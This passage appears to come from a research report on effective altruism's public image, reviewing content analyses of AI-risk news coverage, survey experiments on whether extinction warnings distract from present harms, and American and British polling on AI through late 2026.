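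### Searches, visits, donations and sign-ups

Researchers can also use records of what people do, such as web traffic, which avoid many of the problems with asking them, including overclaiming. Traffic data is available for every day, including the days before an unexpected scandal, and can show how quickly interest disappears. King and colleagues found that visits to the articles in their experiment fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth.

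Records are especially useful for groups too small for a poll to measure. Only two of the 4,890 Pulse respondents named GiveWell as a charity evaluator they had used. A poll could not show whether the number of GiveWell donors had doubled or halved, but GiveWell can check its accounts. Giving What We Can has the date of every pledge, and conference organisers can ask applicants where they first heard of effective altruism. Applicants' answers depend on memory, though, and someone who read several articles before meeting a friend at a student group may mention only the friend.

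Search counts don't show whether people approve of a movement. A person who searches for "effective altruism" after a scandal may want to join or may just want to read about the scandal. Donations are clearer evidence of approval, but in a movement with a few very rich donors, the total depends more on stock prices and those donors' plans than on the movement's reputation, so the number of small donors is a better measure.

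Counting sign-ups only on the day of a spike can exaggerate the effect of news coverage, because some of those people might have signed up the following month anyway. If a website usually gets 20 sign-ups a day and gets 80 the day after a television interview, the interview probably brought in most of the extra 60. But if sign-ups then drop to 15 a day for a week or two, the interview mostly led people to sign up sooner than they would have otherwise.

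The largest gap in these records is that they omit people who never made contact with the movement. A hostile article might bring a hundred curious visitors to a website and persuade a thousand other people never to visit it. The movement's own figures would include only the hundred visitors, so the article would look like good publicity. Measuring the effect on the others would require a survey of people who have never had anything to do with the movement, few of whom will remember the article.

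## What news coverage says about the risks of AI

Critics of AI journalism often complain that it is full of doom. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, dystopian depictions of AI have "far outweighed the utopian ones". In the same article, Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication studies, spoke of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many technologists privately grumble about journalists' obsession with killer robots.

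Content analyses, in which people or software code many articles by fixed rules, mostly contradict this complaint. Between 2022 and 2025, news about AI was largely about products, money, jobs, fake content and biased systems, and extinction was a minor theme. All of these analyses stop before September 2026, when coverage may have changed a great deal.

### How often extinction comes up

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) ran the widest count of AI harms reported in the news, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for 41 AI-related terms and collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms by type.

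| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material and toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
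| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article that reported several types of harm counts in several rows. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 2.8% of the AI articles collected, or roughly 35 a month across all outlets.

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand and agreed on almost all of them, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same harms into plainly wrong categories. The researchers dropped six of their twelve categories because the model handled them badly. In some of the six they kept, it caught at least 70% of the real cases, but more than a third of the cases it flagged were false. If 65% of the articles it flagged for existential risk really were about that, and it caught 75% of all such articles, the true share would be 7.2% × 0.65 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.2%. Even with errors of that size, existential risk would be a small part of the coverage.

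However, an average over 34 months could hide short bursts. If every month had the same number of articles, a share of 5% in 31 months and 30% in the other three would also average about 7%. Bursts would be most likely in March, May and November 2023, the months of the pause letter, the statement on extinction and Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. Someone who followed AI news only in those months might remember it as full of doom.

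Paywalls and dead links are a bigger problem, because they kept Allaham and colleagues from reading roughly three quarters of the articles they found. Their sample therefore leans towards free news and is weaker evidence about the subscription newspapers that many officials read.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team more closely compared coverage in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They collected 31,252 articles from the same period, of which 12,385 reported harms. Both studies drew on the same database and probably share many articles, so they don't confirm each other independently. American outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm, which appeared in 37% of their articles that reported harm. The share was higher in South African outlets (45%), while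 British and Australian outlets wrote slightly more about criminals and propagandists misusing AI (38% and 39%).

The six-country study found "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 20% of the American articles. This category covers both chatbots whose safeguards break easily and machines that might kill everyone, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 6.7% share that the 27-country study found for existential risk in North America.

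### What left-leaning and right-leaning outlets worry about

Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination and toxic content in 36% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 25% for left-leaning ones. The two groups focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a facial recognition tool that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant.

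When writing about safety failures, left-leaning outlets tended to say that AI wasn't good enough, for example because its guardrails were crude. Right-leaning outlets were more likely to say that it might become powerful enough to wipe out humanity. The 27-country study also found existential risk more often in right-leaning outlets' articles on harms (9.1%) than in left-leaning outlets' (6.8%). Before 2025, then, extinction was if anything slightly more of a right-wing theme, which counts against the view that AI doom is a left-wing media campaign.

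These comparisons rest on few articles from right-leaning outlets, which supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania had the highest figure for existential risk in the 27-country study, 23.1%, but they barely feature in the sample. Their figure for societal risks was 61.5%. These percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13, so the sample may include only 13 articles from those outlets.

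### Why some studies find hype and others find alarm

Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they measure different features of the coverage. Imagine a 900-word article headlined "Could this machine end humanity?" that describes a company's new chatbot, includes praise from two of its executives, and mentions extinction in one sentence near the end. Four researchers could record different results for this article and all be right. One coding headlines would record alarm, one coding the tone of the whole text would record enthusiasm, one counting topics would include it under existential risk, and one studying sources would record two people from industry.

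Studies of tone usually find that coverage is positive. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* has the newest sample, 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. It classed 57% of the coverage as positive, rising to 69% for stories about investment. Carma sells media monitoring to businesses that care about this kind of score. Positive stories clustered around product launches, conferences and big investments. A story about Nvidia's soaring sales is positive in tone but doesn't address whether AI is safe. An older review of 30 studies, cited by Nielsen, also found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

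Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a more cautious tone in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded 208 articles for 40 features, such as the benefits and drawbacks mentioned and the people cited. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The most common criticism was that AI didn't work well enough, which appeared in 53% of the articles. Few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses.

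The lead for benefits over costs depends on the choice of newspapers. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and 58% of them emphasised benefits, compared with 29% at the Washington Post, where half the articles emphasised costs. If the three papers counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42% to 40%. Although the study came out in 2026, all the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, so its finding that elite newspapers rarely mentioned extinction describes coverage before ChatGPT.

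*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Malaga, scores 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers on an index of "AI anxiety". The headlines come from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. After the release, the average score rose by 61% in regional papers such as the Manchester Evening News but fell by 7% in national ones such as Le Monde. The index combines nine features of a headline, chosen from a longer list that included question marks, words about the future and AI as the subject of the sentence. A headline such as "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" might therefore score as anxious even though few readers would find it frightening.

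The Malaga researchers also found that the number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. Suppose 10% of headlines were alarming before ChatGPT and 8% afterwards. Readers would still have seen about four times as many alarming headlines, so coverage could have felt more alarming even though it had become slightly calmer on average.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's close reading of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three treated AI's effects as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and commonly compared it with nuclear weapons or climate change. Even a brief comparison like that can make an article about chatbots or trade policy ominous. Magalhães objected less to hype or doom than to the sense of inevitability,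 which he thinks served big technology companies. He wanted newspapers to give more space to people who call for radical resistance to how companies develop AI.

The date of a study matters most for anyone who wants to know about the press today. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a study by Fast and Horvitz, which found growing concern about losing control of AI in 30 years of New York Times coverage, alongside hopes for healthcare. But 2026 was an unusual year. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a panic broke out online that September after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped to set it off. The public's surprise suggests that newspapers had not been full of doom for years, although many of the people surprised may not read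 newspapers. A count of articles from autumn 2026 might well give a figure several times the earlier study's 7%.

### Who gets quoted

AI news mostly quotes people from companies. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the Times called people from companies "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

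A much larger study counted organisations instead of people. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for 'Echoes of influence'*, used a language model to find the organisations named in 37,954 articles about AI published between 2018 and 2024 by eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. Companies or business associations appeared in 89% of the articles, universities and research institutes in 50%, nonprofits in 32% and trade unions in 4%. The Guardian and the Washington Post mentioned nonprofits in 44% of their articles, compared with 32% at the London Times.

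An article can name a company without quoting or praising it, as an article about a lawsuit against Google must. García-García and colleagues had the model rate the tone of each mention. In the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Guardian, the average was slightly negative for business and slightly positive for nonprofits. In the Italian and Spanish papers, it was slightly positive for business.

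The sources cited in an article correlate with how favorably it presents the technology. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article cited people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers who were building the product.

| Whom the article cites | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
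| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This doesn't prove that the sources changed the stories, because a reporter writing about biased software will ring a critic and one covering a product launch will ring the company. Reporters also sometimes disagreed with the people they quoted. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38% of those in the New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% of those in the Wall Street Journal. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight emphasised costs.

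A few famous men get much of the attention in AI news. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 study of British news that found Elon Musk in 12% of articles about AI. In Carma's 2025 sample, Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. OpenAI appeared in more than five times as much coverage as Anthropic. Any attempt by effective altruists to put Anthropic, their favourite company, at the centre of AI news had made little progress by the end of 2025.

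Quoting industry sources does not necessarily make coverage reassuring. Altman and Amodei have both warned about the technology they sell, so a quotation from either could be an advertisement, a warning or both. To find out whether companies set the terms of the debate about extinction, researchers would need to code each claim together with its speaker. Critics who think that warnings of extinction serve as marketing would have better evidence if most of the warnings came from company heads, and a weaker case if most came from academics, nonprofits and people who had resigned.

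### Coverage of effective altruism itself

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of articles that name effective altruism, or a systematic coding of their tone. Claims that the press was favorable to the movement before FTX collapsed and hostile afterwards therefore rest on well-known examples.

Effective altruists have tried some quick checks, with inconsistent results. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, two of them argued about whether FTX still dominated what people wrote about the movement. One searched the web for "Effective Altruism OpenAI" and found that all the top results mentioned FTX. The other searched Twitter for "effective altruism" and had to read 36 posts to find one that did. The first repeated the Twitter search with the newest posts on top and found three posts mentioning FTX in the first ten. The other then tried the same setting and found none in the first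 forty. Their Twitter counts depended on which posts the site happened to show them that day.

Effective altruists who monitor mentions of the movement also report that critical posts outnumber favorable ones and spread further, and that favorable coverage is concentrated in writing about careers, philanthropy and research. A proper count could test this for newspapers. Researchers would need a fixed list of outlets, including those behind paywalls, from 2013 to the end of 2026. Because archives grow over time, they should divide the number of articles about the movement by the total number those outlets published. Searching for "EA" alone would return thousands of stories about the video game company Electronic Arts. Researchers would also have to decide how to treat reprints. When the Japan Times reprinted the story of Jason Trigg, for example, it reached new readers but didn't show that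 a second journalist had formed an opinion of the movement.

The coders would have to separate articles about effective altruism from those that only mention it. Otherwise, reports on Bankman-Fried's trial could dominate the sample, though many gave the movement only a sentence. The coders should also rate each article's tone towards the movement rather than its overall tone. "Bankman-Fried betrayed the charities that trusted him" is harsh about him but sympathetic to the charities, and software that scores overall sentiment would probably mark it as negative. Two people should code each article separately, without seeing the outlet's name or the date, since anyone who knows that an article appeared in December 2022 will expect it to be hostile.

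Researchers would need only about 170 articles from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of hostile articles from 40% to 55%. They should code a similar number about other large philanthropists, because journalists may have become more critical of technology billionaires in general. Coding the articles by month would help most, because it could show whether the tone changed when FTX collapsed, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman a year later, or only when the Trump administration began its attacks.

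## Whether news about AI risk changes public opinion

People who read about the dangers of AI become somewhat more worried about them, at least for a few minutes. The largest experiments find little sign that they then care less about other harms. It is much harder to tell whether years of news coverage have changed national opinion. Americans became far more concerned about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, when the first prominent warnings of extinction appeared, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in those months.

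### Three experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they couldn't choose them later to fit the results.

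Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, another only about harms AI does now, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the tone would be much the same across the three groups.

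Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they were asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question mixed an outcome's probability with its severity. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Participants in the third experiment answered all three questions.

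The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The last column shows whether each result was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because, with 69 registered hypotheses, about three would have passed the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant? |
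|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extinction-type risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
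| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

As expected, the extinction headlines strengthened beliefs about extinction risk, but only by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. Six of the seven results for present harms also increased. Most of those increases could be due to chance, but if the distraction hypothesis were true of readers, most of the results should have decreased.

The one decrease is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small increase. Its reported uncertainty implies a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments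 is a fall of 0.15 points, which would be too small to matter much even if it were real. Still, the two results differ by more than one would expect from chance alone. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind instead of all of them, so one of these differences may have affected the result.

In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction-type ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would harm far more people than a biased hiring decision. Perhaps people rate how much an outcome worries them and pay little attention to how many would suffer from it.

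### What five headlines can't show

By 2024 everyone in these experiments, including the control group, had lived through the warnings of 2023, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines on people who may have already seen dozens. If the earlier coverage had made the whole public care less about biased software, it would have affected all four groups alike, and comparing them would not reveal it.

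Participants can also give both extinction and job losses a nine, whereas legislators have to choose between priorities. In some of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank outcomes, which is closer to the legislators' problem, but their article uses the ratings to test the distraction hypothesis.

When the University of Zurich announced the finding, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that discussing long-term risks distracts individuals from present ones. It describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who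 argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

### Talks, articles and reading lists

Longer texts seem to change people's opinions more. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. The evidence was much stronger for the first change. The readers' answers were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had shifted as if it hadn't, compared with 37 times for the second.

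The same readers' expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed, and the results on whether people would lose control of AI were inconclusive. The second result is surprising because loss of control is the belief such articles address most directly. A small change may have been hard to detect because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading. They also compared readers only with their own earlier answers. Finally, they excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, so the findings may not apply to people who read the news less carefully.

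Hou and colleagues mainly studied another complaint about AI journalism, that it describes software as if it were a person. They gave 718 other participants neutral articles in two versions. For example, one version said that nobody understands how AI models "think", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to what people believed about AI. For editors who worry about frightening readers, an article's claims probably matter more than whether its wording makes AI sound human.

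Books and talks can reach people at even greater length, but their audiences are self-selected. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a physicist, raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity if nobody stops the AI companies rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

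Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their estimates, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The pattern is believable, because people who have already heard an argument many times learn less from hearing it again. But an audience that starts at 50% differs greatly from the public, and from AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. About 180 people attended, and 40 filled in only the first survey. If some of those 40 left early because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high. The speaker also helped write up the results, and attendees who had just listened to him for an hour may not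 have wanted to disappoint him, even anonymously.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The most dramatic result comes from a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. Participants spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more in favour of federal rules. This is also the least reliable result, because participants judged their own change of mind and could easily see which answer was expected. Kestin and Soares asked the same question before and after, which at least makes participants commit to a starting point.

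### Which warnings make people want to act

People who believe a warning may not act on it, and campaigners disagree about whether extinction is a good subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a bad one. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules for AI.

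Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people may discount warnings about AI catastrophe. People reminded of their own death tend to defend the views they already hold and dismiss the reminder. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. They also remember and respond to things they can connect with their own lives, and a child confiding in a chatbot is easier to connect with than a machine taking over the world.

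The first reason, that people instinctively reject reminders of death, is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. If it were right, extinction headlines should have had no effect on beliefs about extinction, or made people deny the danger. Instead, participants accepted the headlines to a modest degree. People may still accept such a message and then put it out of their minds, which would explain why it does so poorly at getting them to act.

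Nuclear weapons don't fit the other two reasons well. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that got the public to care about an issue, but they argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover. That distinction is fair, but it also implies that an accident with a real AI system could make the subject concrete very quickly.

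Someone who shares MIRI's views would also object that a campaign about jobs may recruit voters who want job guarantees or retraining, and who wouldn't mind an extremely dangerous AI system as long as it left them employed. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will create demand for broader rules that also reduce the larger dangers. Their message test can't show whether it would, because that depends on which laws legislators write once voters are angry.

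None of these experiments tested whether people respond differently to a warning when told it came from effective altruists. The closest evidence is in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, which reports Rethink Priorities' tests of different names for the movement's ideas. "Longtermism" was consistently less popular than the alternatives, and people liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well. This gives organisations a reason to avoid "longtermism" when choosing a name, but it doesn't show whether people would reject a safety law because of who supports it.

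Trippenbach and colleagues found that women are more worried about AI than men in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Some effective altruists suspect that the people warning about AI put others off because so many of them are men who work with computers, but male messengers haven't kept women from worrying. Women might worry even more if they heard the warnings from other women.

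### The warnings of 2023 and the polls since then

The open letters of 2023 reached politicians. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess extreme risks, reports that politicians discussed AI's threat to humanity that year in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, before the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November. The backlash was just as fast. The journal Nature ran an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the Washington Post published an article on how universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse".

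Much of the public seemed to agree with the letters when asked. Rethink Priorities polled Americans in June 2023 about that year's one-sentence statement on extinction. In July, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, which Kestin and Soares cite, found that 70% agreed with it. Harvard undergraduates were less convinced, with about 40% agreeing in 2024. It is easy to agree that something should be a global priority when doing so doesn't require giving up another priority.

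Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search figures are usually scaled to their own highest point, so a large spike in 2025 can make modest interest in 2023 look like zero. Still, coverage of the suicides appears to have prompted more searches about AI regulation than the letters signed by hundreds of scientists did.

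Measuring changes in opinion requires asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data notes that such data on AI is rare. The best series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| When Pew asked | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
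|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what it meant, so that year's figures are slightly less comparable with those from other years.

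Almost all of the change happened in the eight months between two Pew surveys. The first began in December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second followed the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The 14-point jump is far too large to be sampling error. The warnings may have frightened people, but people may also have tried a chatbot and found it unnervingly good, or read that it would take their jobs. Pew's surveys are too far apart to separate these explanations. A poll in late February 2023, after ChatGPT became famous and before the pause letter, would have been more useful for separating them than all the later polls.

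Concern has stayed roughly flat since August 2023, which is evidence against the view that warnings steadily build concern. The public has heard many warnings in that time, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which came out between Pew's last two surveys. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose two points over that year, which could easily be chance. However, the question may hide some increase in concern because it asks only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and very worried in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

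The average also doesn't show changes within particular groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of people under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of that age group has been.

There is no comparable series for belief in extinction risk, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey from March 2026, found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. In September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and 73% were at least somewhat concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. Fear may have grown in between, since the online panic about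 AI happened in September. But "could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause", and nobody can say how much of the 32-point difference comes from each.

Polls on regulation have a similar gap. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a repeated Fox News question, but that question measures voters' confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly, not whether they want it to. The share who were confident went from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. RealClearPolling interprets this as a growing belief that the government will fail, but three points is within the usual error of such polls. Even a real fall would be hard to interpret, since people who think the government is bad at regulating might want stricter laws or none.

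### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) examined five surveys with randomly recruited respondents. By late 2026, Americans were negative about AI on every measure it could find in them. In an Ipsos survey from October, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Roser left out surveys whose panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

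Most Americans also want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The poll followed the September panic and calls for a slowdown from heads of AI companies. But 63% had already said AI was advancing too quickly in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did, so the two polls aren't exactly comparable, but they don't suggest that the events of September changed opinion much on this question.

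Other polls do suggest that concern rose that month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey of Americans from September 18 to 21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. Perhaps people who already thought AI was moving too fast became more worried about it. Pew's next survey may show whether the rise lasted.

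The clearest change may have been a widening gap between the parties. In late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. Some of this may be an artefact, because the two pollsters asked the question differently. But President Trump had come out against slowing AI down between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, although more than half still thought AI was advancing too quickly.

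### Chatbots, jobs and electricity bills

People might worry about AI because of their own experience with it, not only because of the news. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. If using AI generally made people more worried, or less, such a rapid change should have shown up in Pew's figures from June 2025 and June 2026. It didn't, so either using AI makes little difference or it reassures about as many people as it disturbs.

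CBS News (2026) found in May that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that this was because they knew AI better. But in March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs, and that use of AI was rising while opinions of it worsened. Familiarity with AI evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the British public uses AI every week despite its concerns.

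Fear of job losses has grown more clearly than general concern about AI. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year, and from 62% to 75% among adults under 30. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway near his home. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

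However, jobs and news coverage overlap as explanations. Theusch hasn't lost his job to a machine, and most people who expect AI to cut jobs must have got the idea from something other than losing their own. Job losses were among the most common harms in news about AI from 2022 to 2024. The press may therefore have made people more worried about AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

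People can oppose AI because of its data centres without having an opinion about what AI can do. RealClearPolling reported a poll in which 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% for job losses. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states.

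Those votes aren't a reliable measure of opinion on superintelligence, because a resident can vote against a data centre over a power bill and a noisy cooling system while using ChatGPT every evening. But dislike of AI might have strengthened the opposition. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same large building, with the same demand for power and water, as a data centre to half the respondents and as a factory to the other half. Data centres can't explain much of the 2023 jump, though, because hardly any towns were voting on them then.

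Questioning the same people repeatedly would also help, since researchers can see from two separate samples only that the average has moved. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 93% of its February and March respondents in June and July. With such a panel, researchers could check whether people who became more worried had beforehand started using AI, heard about a nearby data centre, or read about extinction.

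### Being worried and putting AI first

Large majorities worry about AI, but few voters treat it as a reason to vote one way or the other. The June 2026 article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, in the magazine The Argument, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while just 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

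Out of every 100 voters, 27 thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only about 2 of those 27 listed AI as a top issue. About 4 others listed it as a top issue without thinking extinction was likely. That means roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% of everyone else. Rounding could move these figures by a few points, but expecting extinction appears to do very little to make AI a voting issue.

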